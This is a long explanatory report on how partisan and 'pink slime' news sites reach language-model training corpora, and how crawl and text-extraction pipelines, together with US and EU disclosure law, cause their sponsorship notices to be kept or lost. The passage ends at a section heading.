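# Loss of sponsorship and provenance signals when partisan websites enter AI training data

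## Politically funded websites and how web text becomes training data

Political parties, campaigns, advocacy groups, wealthy donors and governments pay for websites that present their positions as local news, policy research or news digests. Some of these sites carry a sponsorship notice that states who paid. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect web text in bulk, including text from these sites. The software that prepares the text for training usually keeps the article but often removes the notice. This raises the question of whether a model learns something different when the sponsor's name appears on the web page but not in the training copy.

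The DuPage Policy Journal looks like a newspaper from the Chicago suburbs. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’*, the paper attributed its funding "in part" to "advocacy groups who share our beliefs in limited government." A reader who notices that disclosure can discount an article about a school board race accordingly. A model trained on the article alone doesn't see the disclosure, though it may have learned about the paper's reputation from other pages.

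An article's text and the loss of its sponsorship notice can each affect a model trained on it. A lab could separate the two effects by training one model without the article, a second with the article and its notice, and a third with the article but not the notice. If the first model differs from both of the others, the text had an effect. If the second differs from the third, losing the notice had an effect. A paid article might well shift a model's answers by the same amount with or without its notice, in which case preserving notices would not reduce the shift.

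### From web page to model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t. The tokens after the bar are the only information from the document that the model uses for each prediction, so a web address or funding notice can affect the prediction only if it remains in the text. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but most of what it can recall about a subject such as an Ohio senator comes from pretraining.

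The documents that go into this process make up the training corpus. Its web portion usually starts with data from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit founded in 2007. Common Crawl's crawler follows links from page to page and stores each page's code, its address and the time of the visit. It samples most sites rather than copying them in full. The nonprofit releases a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and anyone can download it for free. OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl in 2020, and Google built its widely used C4 corpus from a single month's crawl. The leading labs now also run their own crawlers and publish little about what they keep.

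The raw crawl contains the whole page, including the footer. Sponsorship notices tend to disappear later, when an extractor (a program that keeps a page's main text and discards menus, advertisements and footers) converts the page's code to plain text.

Training differs from retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages when a user asks a question and reads them before answering. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, and a page can appear in an answer the day it goes online. The best-known recent finding about partisan sites and chatbots concerns retrieval. *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), a digest item from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), carries the opening of an article by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The analysts found that leading chatbots cited such sites nearly half the time on candidates and issues the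 sites had covered. That figure doesn't show whether the same sites influenced the chatbots through training.

### Pink slime and openly partisan outlets

"Pink slime" first meant a beef by-product that meat companies add to ground beef as filler. Journalists borrowed the term for websites that imitate local newspapers. *Explaining pink slime* (Rijo, 2026) describes a site that has a place name, a masthead and a steady run of stories about school boards and county budgets, but no newsroom, and whose operator is neither local nor a news organisation. Some of these sites have no politics and exist to sell advertising. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) covered one called Prism, which a media-literacy specialist at the Poynter Institute classed as pink slime although it doesn't appear to publish political material.

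Political pink slime sites differ from openly partisan outlets mostly in presentation. Horne and Gruppi (2024), in *NELA-PS*, contrast them with Breitbart and Newsmax, two national conservative outlets, because pink slime sites pose as neutral and local and operate in networks. Horne and Gruppi add that the money behind an outlet like Breitbart may be just as hard to trace. Secrecy about funding therefore doesn't distinguish the two groups, and neither does partisanship, which is as old as American newspapers. The Center for Health Journalism quotes the journalism scholar Matthew Pressman on the party papers of a century ago, which often announced their leanings in their titles, as the Pawnee Republican did. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime journalism and a history of media manipulation in America*, the modern sites exploit a comparatively recent assumption that news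 outlets are independent.

### Metric Media

The largest political network is Metric Media, which Brian Timpone, Dan Proft and Bradley Cameron founded in 2019. Timpone is a former broadcast reporter, and Proft once ran for governor of Illinois as a Republican. In *How ‘Pink Slime’ Publishers Are Weaponizing FOIA* (2026), published in Columbia Journalism Review, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported that the network had nearly 1,200 sites, with names like Chicago City Wire and Buckeye Reporter, and published more than 1.3 million stories in 2025. The Associated Press publishes about 459,000 a year. Few Metric Media stories have bylines, and those bylines are often fake names.

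Metric Media doesn't disclose its backers. Its affiliated nonprofit took in $10 million in 2024, up from $6 million the year before. During the 2022 election cycle, companies in the network received $7.5 million from two political action committees and a nonprofit that the conservative donor Richard Uihlein supports. Timpone has replied that the New York Times doesn't disclose its funding either and has partisan views too. This is a poor comparison because the Times belongs to a listed company that publishes its accounts. Timpone openly says that the network uses AI, which he says just replaces "the writing part of the process."

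These sites mostly publish nonpolitical material, such as high school sports statistics, church schedules and gas prices. Kennedy, in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, gives the example of North Boston News, a site full of this material and named for a place that doesn't exist. Philip Napoli, a public policy professor at Duke University, calls them "sleeper sites" that wait for a political moment. He and a colleague collected 217,000 distinct articles from the network over 78 days after the 2020 election and found that software had generated 97 percent of them. Horne and Gruppi cite the same study as finding that 76 percent of the articles written by people concerned election fraud. Those shares work out to about 5,000 fraud stories, a little over 2 percent of the output. This is a rough minimum for the political share, because some automated stories also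 had a political use, including a batch on rejection rates for absentee ballots. Someone who checked a few random pages from one of these sites before adding it to a training corpus would still most likely see only nonpolitical material.

### What the NELA-PS dataset contains

Horne and Gruppi built the fullest public record of these networks. From March 2021 to January 2024, their software checked the sites' news feeds twice a day and saved every new article. It collected 7,910,965 articles from 1,093 outlets. Metric Media accounts for 967 of the outlets and almost seven million of the articles. The rest come from networks that appear to have ties to Metric Media, such as Local Government Information Services, which publishes the DuPage Policy Journal.

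Horne and Gruppi compared the collection with articles from 313 local news outlets they had vetted as authentic, and the comparison shows clear signs of automation. Among ordinary local papers, a few publish a lot and many publish little, whereas the pink slime outlets each published about the same amount. Daily output across the pink slime networks varied between roughly 1,000 and 30,000 articles, while the real papers' output mostly stayed between 1,500 and 3,500. The average pink slime article was 134 words long, compared with 517 for the real ones. They also found that the 1,072 sites still online in January 2024 shared only 16 internet addresses (the numbers that identify servers).

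To trace copying, they represented each article as a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that article and rare in others. They compared articles published within the same five-day window. If two articles scored above 0.85 on cosine similarity, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the later one counted as a copy of the earlier. The pink slime outlets copied heavily from one another, while the authentic papers shared very little. Over three periods of about five months, the pink slime sites also took 12,447 articles from the Associated Press and 36,063 from authentic local outlets. A crawler that visits a Metric Media site may therefore collect a wire story that someone else reported, or a template story that many sister sites also carry.

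For that reason, Horne and Gruppi warn against treating the dataset as a collection of fake news. Much of it is syndicated reporting or text that software generated from real public data. They also advise against training chatbots on it because it may contain offensive and false content. Their advice covers the dataset, but any crawler can collect the same articles from the original websites, which are open and have no paywall.

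NELA-PS covers only networks that belong to Metric Media or seem connected to it, and none of them is left-leaning. Applying its findings about automation and copying to left-leaning sites would therefore require separate evidence.

### Courier Newsroom and the argument over the label

On the left, the argument is mostly about Courier Newsroom. Acronym, a nonprofit that ran digital campaigns for Democrats, launched it in 2019. The company, which now calls itself COURIER, lists 11 newsrooms around the country, including sites in Nevada, North Carolina and Michigan.

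Steven Brill, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, told the Center for Health Journalism for *The liberal versions of the pink slime press* (2023) that "the real bad actor is Courier News in the swing states." In 2020 OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, reported that most of Courier's sites had failing grades from NewsGuard, largely because they didn't disclose their Democratic perspective and lacked financial transparency. Courier's head of communications, R.C. Di Mezzo, defended its approach by arguing that many issues don't have two sides of equal weight: "We don't pretend to be an organization that does both sides." The American Independent, another left-leaning publisher with state editions in battleground states, has argued that its writers produce real stories under their real names.

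These replies answer the charge of automation fairly well, but they are a weaker answer to NewsGuard's charge, which was about disclosure. The grades are six years old, though, and by September 2026 Courier's politics were hard to miss on its national home page. The donation link led to ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, and Courier promised that one newsletter would keep an eye on "MAGA extremism." But a crawl stores each page separately, so an article from the Nevada site arrives without the national home page. A disclosure is therefore useful for training only if it is on the article's own page.

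The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* treats pink slime as a subset of partisan local news and discusses its left-wing example in a separate chapter on alternative approaches to partisan media. Whether Courier is pink slime depends on whether automation or concealment defines the term. Under either definition, Courier is politically funded, and so is Texas Scorecard on the right, which a political consultancy set up as an "independent newsroom" in 2020. The conservative donor Tim Dunn chairs Texas Scorecard, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink Slime Never Went Away* (2025) describes no separation between its political funding and its ownership.

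In the 2026 midterm elections, both sides used lookalike sites that are harder to defend. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* counts more than sixty websites that resemble local Ohio outlets and belong to partisan networks. One of them, TiffinOhio, belongs to a company that has six sites and is registered at a Chicago apartment. Its publisher had worked on Democratic campaigns, and the Tow Center couldn't verify the identities of its four staff reporters. Most of its stories are republished from established newsrooms, a practice also found on the right. Another site, the Buckeye Bulletin, has ties to a nonprofit affiliated with a large conservative donor club in California. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a similar pair in Alaska, relaying local reporting that American Independent Media was behind The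 Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator.

These operators seem to be targeting mainly voters, and if their text ends up in a training corpus, that is probably a by-product. Democratic groups spent over a million dollars on Facebook advertisements for TiffinOhio's stories alone, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) puts spending on social media advertising for pink slime sites ahead of key elections in the millions of dollars.

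### State networks and false institutes

Governments use the same disguise. In 2024 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries to a public relations firm in Shenzhen, China. The Russian Pravda network, which republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is a larger example. State broadcasters such as RT and CGTN are openly partisan, and their links to their governments are public knowledge. Some other sites with government money don't hide it either. Clock Tower X, an American firm that builds websites on Israel's behalf, has registered as a foreign agent.

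Front organisations rely on the authority of research rather than on people's trust in local news, publishing policy papers and commentary under the name of an institute or foundation. For example, the Strategic Culture Foundation published an online journal of international affairs. The US Treasury sanctioned the foundation in 2021 and said that Russia's foreign intelligence service directed it. Openly political think tanks, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, also argue for a side, but their political leanings are public.

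### How many sites there are

Nobody has a complete count, and the published figures are easy to confuse because many are close to 1,200. NewsGuard estimated in 2023 that there were 1,202 pink slime sites in the whole United States, almost as many as the country's remaining daily papers. The Tow Center counted nearly 1,200 in 2026 for Metric Media alone. Horne and Gruppi started from a list of 1,203 outlets, of which 110 had no working news feed.

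The number of sites is a poor guide to the amount of text they publish. Metric Media has claimed on its website that it publishes more than five million articles a month, but NELA-PS contains fewer than eight million from a period of almost three years. Horne and Gruppi believe NELA-PS holds nearly everything published by the listed outlets with working feeds. The Tow Center's count for 2025 works out to about 3,600 stories a day, well below the peaks of 2021 to 2023. Timpone says he wants to expand to ten thousand sites.

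## Signals that show who paid for a text and where it first appeared

A reader of a story on a donor-funded site might want to know who paid for it, who owns the site, who wrote the story and whether another outlet published it first. A publisher can disclose one of these facts while hiding the others, so it helps to define them separately. Whether the source is trustworthy and whether the story is correct are also separate questions.

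Sponsorship means paying for a text or having someone else produce or distribute it on one's behalf. The European Union's political advertising law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines the sponsor as the party that requests or benefits from an advertisement, and separately requires the payer's name if someone else pays. Ownership is control of the outlet. Authorship is who wrote the words. It is part of provenance, which also includes the first publisher, the address, the date and any later copies. Credibility is how much reason a reader has to believe a source before checking its claims, which is roughly what NewsGuard tries to measure with its grades. Truth is whether the claims match the facts.

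A story's sponsorship, ownership, authorship, repost chain and accuracy are separate properties, and so is its publisher's credibility. Suppose a reporter at a fictional newspaper, the Elm County Record, correctly writes that the county raised its property tax by 4 percent. If a taxpayers' lobby had paid the Record to run the same story, only the sponsorship would be different. If a donor buys the paper next year, the archived story will have a new owner but the same text. If the Record had used software to write identical sentences from the county's data, the authorship would be different. If another site copies the story, the repost chain grows by one. If the Record prints a series of fabricated stories the following month, its credibility falls, but the tax story is still accurate. If a county clerk had misread the figure to the reporter, the story would have been false even though the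 reporter was honest and the paper independent.

### Where the signals are

Publishers leave evidence in several places of who paid for an article and where it first appeared. The location of the evidence largely determines whether it stays with the article when someone copies it.

| Place | Typical signals | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Article body | Byline, place and date line, "originally published by", a paid-for line at the top | Author, first publisher, sponsor |
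| Page footer | "Paid for by" line, copyright line | Sponsor, owner |
| Separate "about" page | Staff list, funding statement | Owner, sponsor |
| HTML (the page's code) | Canonical address, author, publisher and date fields, sponsored-link attribute, funder field | Provenance, occasionally sponsor |
| Web address | Domain name, a folder called "sponsored" or "press-releases" | Publisher, type of content |
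| Off the site | Government filings, ownership databases, ratings | Owner, sponsor, credibility |

The HTML looks like the most promising place to find these signals, since programs can read it without interpreting the page. It can include a canonical address, which the publisher designates as the page's main address so that visits through links with tracking codes count as visits to the same page. A site that republishes an article can also identify the first publisher by setting the canonical address to that of the original article.

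In practice the fields are sometimes wrong or missing. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), a blog's digest of new federal rules, has a correct canonical address and site name. But its publisher field contains the Facebook page of WordPress.com, the company that hosts the blog, presumably because the hosting software filled it in. Its recorded modification time is also 45 minutes earlier than its publication time. The fields on the page for Aaron and Hickey's *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026), a podcast episode, name both speakers and point to the publisher's own Facebook page. The header tags of the law firm Wiley's alert *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* include a canonical address and a title but no author or date.

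None of the three pages has a header tag for a funder. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, has fields called "funder" and "sponsor", and another in which a news organisation can link to a statement about its ownership and funding. Filling them in is voluntary, and a site that poses as a local paper has no reason to do so. Publishers can add the sponsored-link attribute, which Google introduced in 2019, to a link that someone paid for, so that search engines don't treat it as a recommendation. The attribute applies only to the link, so a paid article with no outgoing links can't carry it.

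Web addresses are more dependable. An American address that ends in .gov belongs to an official government organisation, as the banner on the Federal Election Commission's *Advertising and disclaimers* page states. But a domain name only identifies the site that served the copy. The website of Die Linke, a left-wing German party, hosts a word-for-word copy of the European Commission's *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2025/1410 der Kommission* (2025), the German text of the EU's rules on labels for political advertisements. Someone who sorted documents by domain alone would file this law as party material, although the name of the EU's official journal appears throughout it.

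An extractor can delete a footer when it pulls an article's text from the page. It can't delete a signal kept off the site, such as a government filing, but somebody has to connect that filing to the article, usually through the domain name or the name of the company behind the site. An "about" page is closer to the article, since it is on the same site but on a different page.

### Foreign agents in the United States

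The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies to people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, party or company. Those who have to register must also label the "informational materials" they distribute. The labelling section of the U.S. Code is still headed *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), although "informational materials" replaced "political propaganda" in its text in 1995. The agent must state conspicuously that it is distributing the materials on behalf of the foreign principal and that more information is on file with the Justice Department, according to the amendment notes that CustomsMobile reproduces.

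That statement identifies the sponsor, which the EU defines as the party on whose behalf someone acts. It doesn't have to include who wrote the text or how much was paid.

The duty applies to agents "within the United States", so a public relations firm that runs false local news sites entirely from Shenzhen does not have to give American readers notice under this section. Neither does an unconnected website that later copies an agent's article. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* also mentions exemptions from both registration and labelling for some agents and activities. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, an agent who circulates material to two or more people must file two copies with the Attorney General within 48 hours. This filing may still connect the text to the government behind it, even if every website drops the notice.

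The placement rules date from a time when text was published on paper. The federal regulation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Labeling informational materials* requires an agent to mark "prints" conspicuously at the beginning, in the language of the text. Other materials need only an accompanying statement, and broadcasts need a spoken or written introduction. A notice at the top of an article would have a fair chance of staying with the text. But a web page isn't obviously a print, so a statement in the footer could plausibly be enough.

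The Justice Department has been revising its Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) rules since 2021 and proposed new ones in January 2025. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department said in August 2026 that it was considering a final version with many of those proposals, including "requested clarity on labeling digital media", but gave no date. Wiley's alert describes criminal enforcement as relatively quiet since 2025, though the department publicly warned in September 2026 that failing to register can bring criminal and civil penalties.

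### Paid political content under US election law

In American election law, a sponsorship notice is called a "disclaimer". The federal rule, *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* (eCFR), requires political committees to put one on their public websites and all their public communications. Online, anyone else needs one only for a public communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate or asks for contributions. If no candidate authorised the message, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name with a street address, telephone number or web address.

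Whether a message needs a disclaimer depends almost entirely on whether it counts as a "public communication". *Internet Communications* (2006), a Federal Election Commission rule, first brought paid internet advertisements into that definition. The disclaimer rule now covers messages that someone pays to place or promote on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. An article on the publisher's own site is outside the definition, so a company that isn't a political committee can run any number of articles there supporting a Senate candidate without a disclaimer. If a political committee then pays Facebook to promote one of them, as Democratic groups did on a large scale with stories from TiffinOhio, the Facebook advertisement needs a disclaimer. The rule doesn't require one on the article itself, which is the page that a crawler is likely to collect.

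Under the press exemption, what a news outlet spends on a news story, commentary or editorial doesn't count as a campaign contribution or expenditure. This applies to websites as well as newspapers, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. Ownership by a wealthy donor or a nonprofit that isn't a political committee doesn't disqualify it. Since organisations become political committees largely through campaign spending, an exempt outlet can publish partisan stories without becoming a committee that must label its website. The exemption also protects ordinary newspapers that endorse candidates, and it is hard to see how Congress could withdraw it from pink slime sites without someone in government deciding who is a real journalist.

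Where a disclaimer is compulsory, the rule concerns whether people can see it. Online text must be large enough to read, contrast with its background and be visible "without taking any action". If a full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of an advertisement, the sponsor can use a short one with its name and put the rest one step away, behind a link or in text that appears on hover. The rule does not require a machine-readable version. It also lists a committee's whole website as a single item that needs a disclaimer, and does not expressly require the disclaimer to be repeated on every page.

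The commission has been unable to enforce any of this. It needs four members to act, and its chair, Broussard (2026), wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* on April 30, 2026 that it still didn't have them. Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service explains that the law stays in effect during such a gap and that the commission can enforce it once a quorum returns. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* reports that two nominees awaiting Senate confirmation would give the commission four members.

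### Labels and notices in the European Union

The EU regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages from anyone else that could influence, and are meant to influence, an election, a referendum or a piece of legislation. Because it includes legislation, it is broader than the American rule, which is mostly about candidates.

The regulation is also narrower because its labelling duties apply to advertising services, which are normally paid for. According to its preamble, only the separate chapter on targeting covers work that an organisation does in-house. A European party therefore doesn't have to label an article it writes and posts on its own website, whereas an American political committee must put a disclaimer on its website.

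Editorial content is also exempt unless a third party pays specifically for its preparation or publication. The labelling rules therefore probably do not cover a donor who funds a newsroom in general rather than particular articles. The preamble extends the duties to artificial arrangements that would get around them, but a regulator would first have to find the arrangement.

A paid political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one and names the sponsor and any organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also mention any election or legislation concerned and any use of targeting, and either include a fuller transparency notice or show where to find one. That notice covers the payer, if different from the sponsor, the amounts spent, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU. The regulation also requires the label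 to stay in place if someone disseminates the advertisement further. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to dealing with copies, but the duty applies to publishers of political advertising, and an AI company that copies a page into a training corpus is probably not one.

Of these notices, only the EU's transparency notice must be machine-readable, and only if the advertisement is available electronically. The German text of the Commission's rules describes this as a format that software can process without human help, such as JSON or XML. The label doesn't have to meet this standard. Usually the label is on the page and the notice is behind a link, so a crawler that stores the page without following the link gets the sponsor's name in ordinary prose but none of the structured data.

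Rules on how sponsorship labels look may make the labels harder to preserve. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) treats a label as inadequate if it doesn't stand out clearly from the advertisement, and the American rule for print requires a box set apart from the other contents. Looking different from the surrounding text makes a sponsor's name easier for people to notice, but it may also cause an extractor to discard the name.

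A planned public repository could make up for some of this. Large platforms will have to provide access to their political advertisements through it, and other online publishers will have to submit theirs within 72 hours of publication. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026), each entry will contain the contents of the transparency notice, information that identifies the advertisement, and its permanent web address where one exists. The identifying information may include the advertisement's full text. Someone preparing a training corpus could then match a page that had lost its label to an entry by address or text and find the sponsor. In September 2026, the Commission was still working to establish the repository, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* page.

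It may also hold less than its designers hoped, because Meta, TikTok and Google have their own bans on political advertisements, and where those bans are enforced there are no advertisements to label. Liberties' *Hungary Monitoring TTPA DSA Phase II* covers enforcement of the bans in Hungary up to February 2026.

### Four constructed pages

Four invented pages show how the definitions and laws apply to particular texts. Each example assumes a copy that keeps everything the publisher put on the page, including its code and web address.

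Elm County Future, an American political committee, has an article on its website praising a candidate for Congress. The page's footer reads "Paid for by Elm County Future. Not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee", followed by the committee's web address. A complete copy of the page would include the sponsor's name but not the committee's donors, who appear only in its filings with the Federal Election Commission. If software copies the article without the footer, it omits the sponsorship disclosure that the law required.

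The Elm County Courier-Post is a pink slime site. A company with no public owner runs it on a donor's money, and it publishes the same praise for the same candidate without a byline or a funding notice. No disclaimer is required, because the company isn't a political committee and the article is on its own site. So even a perfect copy, with the article, the newspaper-like name and the web address, would include no disclosure. Any political effect on a model would have to come from the article itself. If the pipeline drops the web address, a researcher can no longer look it up in a list of known networks such as the one behind NELA-PS.

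In the constructed wire service example, a gas producers' association writes a press release against a methane bill and pays a distributor to carry it. The association is both author and sponsor, and the distributor is the publisher. Targeted News Service, a real distributor, carries releases from federal agencies and members of Congress and has sections for trade associations, think tanks, unions and political parties. On the example page, the association's name appears in the opening line and in a "Source" line at the end, while the web address and publisher field contain only the distributor's name. A perfect copy would keep both names, but a copy that lost the opening and closing lines and kept the publisher field would be worse than one with no label at all, because the release would look like the distributor's own reporting. The EU regulation would probably require a label here, since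 the association paid to influence legislation. The American election rule wouldn't, as long as the association isn't a political committee and the release neither urges a vote for or against a candidate nor asks for contributions.

The last page is from the website of a commercial newspaper with a good reputation. A foreign ministry wrote the article, which defends a trade agreement, and a consultant in Washington placed it under the name of an invented economist. The newspaper printed it as ordinary commentary. If the consultant had to register under FARA, leaving out the notice was illegal, but the page still lacks it. Even a perfect copy would contain a false author and a real newspaper's name, with no mention of the ministry. The newspaper's name correctly records where the article appeared, but it would lead readers to trust the article more than they should, though every figure in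 it could be correct. If the consultant filed copies with the Justice Department, the filing would reveal the sponsor, but someone would have to match it to the article by its text, because the newspaper's domain name wouldn't identify the ministry.

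## How a crawl pipeline removes these signals

Elm County Future, the invented political committee, put a "Paid for by" line in the footer of its article. A crawl pipeline, the sequence of programs that turns web pages into a training corpus, can lose that line at almost every step. The programmers who wrote these steps were mostly trying to remove menus, cookie warnings and duplicate text. A sponsorship notice resembles these because it is short, is usually at the edge of the page, and has the same wording on every page of the site.

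Other signals fare differently:

| Step | Footer notice | "About" page | Credit line in the article | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Stays, unless a script adds it | Arrives only if the crawler visits it | Stays | Goes into the record's header |
| Extraction from the page's code | Usually disappears | Becomes a separate document | Usually stays | Stays in a database field |
| Line and page filters | Disappears if it looks like a fragment | May fail as a list of names | Stays if it looks like a sentence | No change |
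| Removal of repeated lines | Disappears on large sites | Mostly stays | Disappears if the wording is standard | No change |
| Near-duplicate removal | Disappears with a deleted copy | May disappear if sister sites share it | Disappears with a deleted copy | Disappears with a deleted copy |
| Joining into sequences | May end up apart from the article | Has no connection to the article | May end up apart from the article | Stays out of the text |

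### Fetching and Common Crawl's file types

Common Crawl's crawler requests a page from a server and stores the response without running the page's scripts. If a script adds the sponsorship label after the page loads, even the raw copy lacks it. A site that needs scripts to display anything contributes almost no text. The crawler also truncates very large files, which often removes the footer because it usually comes last in a page's code.

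An "about" page has its own address, so the crawler treats it like any other page. Common Crawl collects only some of the pages on most sites, so it may collect a story in March and the page naming the site's owner in June, or never.

Common Crawl publishes each page in two main forms. The raw form (WARC) contains the server's full response, including the page's code, and a header that records the address and time of the visit. The plain-text form (WET) contains the words of the page without the code. The program that makes WET files doesn't separate the article from the rest of the page, so menus and footers stay in. But it discards machine-readable fields in the code, such as the canonical address or a funder field, because they aren't part of the visible text.

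A corpus built from WET files starts with most footer notices still in place. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-known open corpora of this kind: Google's C4, Together's RedPajama and the Allen Institute's Dolma. Most newer open corpora start from the raw files and run their own extractor because doing so removes more of the text around the article. FineWeb and RefinedWeb use an extractor called trafilatura, DCLM uses resiliparse, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper describes a custom extractor that Meta didn't release.

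### What the extractors delete

Resiliparse is the simplest of the three. Its *HTML2Text* documentation page has an example similar to the Elm County case. The test page contains a menu, a heading, a little text and a footer with a copyright line. With the default settings, the output includes the copyright line. Setting the "main_content" option to true removes both the menu and the copyright line. The option applies rules that remove navigation, sidebars, footers and "some ads".

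A single setting largely determines whether a footer notice is kept. It is off by default, according to Resiliparse, but Li and colleagues report that DCLM turned it on. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* shows that it is also on by default in the company's own data preparation software. Even with the setting off, the program extracts only visible text from the body of the page and skips scripts. Publishers who fill in Schema.org's funder field usually do so inside a script block, so that information is lost whether the setting is on or off.

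NVIDIA's software also requires a stopword density of at least 0.32, meaning that stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "by") must make up at least 32 percent of a paragraph. On an ordinary English stopword list, "Paid for by Elm County Future" just passes, with two stopwords out of six words. "Sponsored by the Elm County Growth Alliance" has two out of seven, or 29 percent, so it fails even at the top of an article, where no footer rule would remove it.

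Trafilatura works through several lists of HTML elements (the labelled blocks that make up a page's code). It first deletes certain elements along with everything inside them. html-cleaning, a separate library with a preset that imitates trafilatura, names 50 such elements, including the footer, the navigation menu, the date element and "aside", which web designers use for boxes next to the main text. The preset also removes the "head", the invisible part of the code that holds fields such as the canonical address. For another 18 elements, including "small" and "address", it deletes the tags but keeps the words. A line of small print directly under an article would therefore stay, but the same line inside a footer element would be deleted.

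The "aside" rule could remove the European labels. They have to stand out from the advertisement, so a designer could sensibly put one in an aside. Trafilatura discards asides by default, according to its *Settings and customization*. A user can change this with one line of code, but would have to know that the asides contained something important.

Trafilatura then searches for blocks by the names that web designers gave them, a step described in its code as rule-based deletion of "targeted document sections". The documentation page *CompiledXpaths* for kawat, a Rust version of trafilatura, lists the targets as navigation, footers, ads and so on. In kawat's tests, the rules also match an ordinary block named "footer", so avoiding the official footer element doesn't protect a notice. Finally, trafilatura deletes blocks, lists and paragraphs that consist largely of links, making a second pass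 to catch what the first one missed.

Readability, a program that web browsers use to show an article without clutter, has the word "sponsor" in its rules. Trafilatura falls back on a Python version of Readability, or on jusText, when its own rules produce a poor result. In *Obsidian Web Clipper Bookmarklet to save articles and pages from the web*, the GitHub user kaytwo reproduces a JavaScript version of the Readability code. Its list of names that are unlikely to belong to an article includes "footer" and "sponsor". A second list makes exceptions for names that contain "article", "content", "main" or "and". At this stage, Readability would therefore remove a block named "sponsor-notice" but keep blocks named "sponsored-content" or "sponsor-brand", the latter because "brand" contains "and".

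The programmers presumably wanted to remove advertisements, but the rule can also delete a sponsorship notice because its publisher labelled it clearly. The sponsor is more likely to appear in the training text if the publisher gives the block a meaningless name instead of "sponsor-notice".

JusText classifies each paragraph by its stopwords, links and length, then reconsiders the result in light of the neighbouring paragraphs, according to the documentation of justext, a Rust version. It does not use names. By default, a paragraph under 70 characters counts as short, and one with more than a fifth of its characters inside links counts as boilerplate. turbohtml's *From boilerpy3*, a guide to another extraction library, gives the same two limits for its jusText setting.

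Elm County Future's two-sentence notice is about 90 characters long, and roughly four in ten of its words are stopwords. jusText therefore puts it in an uncertain middle category and keeps or discards it based on the neighbouring text. It would probably keep the notice directly under the article's last paragraph, but would discard it between a row of menu links and the bottom of the page. If the footer says only "Paid for by Elm County Future" and the committee's name is a link, 17 of the 29 characters are link text, and jusText discards the line whatever is next to it. It also discards any paragraph with a copyright sign, and footers often put the copyright line and the funding line together.

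A credit line inside the article, such as "This story first appeared in the Elm County Record", is more likely to survive all three extractors because none of them has a rule against that wording. The main risk at this stage is that a link to the original story, which a conscientious republisher would add, will cause an extractor to remove the line.

### Most pages came through only one extractor

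The extractor also affects whether the article itself reaches the corpus. Li and colleagues ran the same raw pages through resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then applied the filters and duplicate removal that produce DCLM's main dataset. Of the pages that survived in at least one of the three versions, 61 percent survived in only one.

This happens because the later filters work on the extracted text rather than the page. The main one is a small classifier that scores each document for quality and, in the standard setup, keeps the top 11 percent. Different extractors produce different text from the same page, so a page can pass in one version and fail in another. Chance also contributes, because duplicate removal ran separately on each version and may have kept different copies of the same story. But when Li and colleagues combined the versions and removed duplicates again, the token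 count fell by only 7 to 8 percent, so this kind of chance probably explains a small part of the gap.

For some sites, inclusion in the corpus depends largely on which extractor the pipeline uses. Li and colleagues found that in 7.6 percent of web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, at least four-fifths of those pages came from a single extractor. They didn't examine political sites or notices, so it's unclear whether pink slime sites are among these domains.

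On standard English tests, no extractor consistently produced better models. A developer who chooses by test scores therefore has no reason to prefer an extractor that keeps notices, and couldn't tell from the scores if the chosen one deletes them. In one of the larger comparisons, resiliparse produced 193 billion tokens of text, trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion. More text doesn't necessarily mean more notices, since DCLM's resiliparse setting removes footers.

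Li and colleagues recommend combining the three extractors' versions to get more data. When more than one version of a page survives, the combination keeps only one, chosen either at random or by a fixed order that puts resiliparse first. If only the jusText version kept the sponsor's name, the fixed order would discard the name whenever another version of the page had also survived.

### Line and page filters

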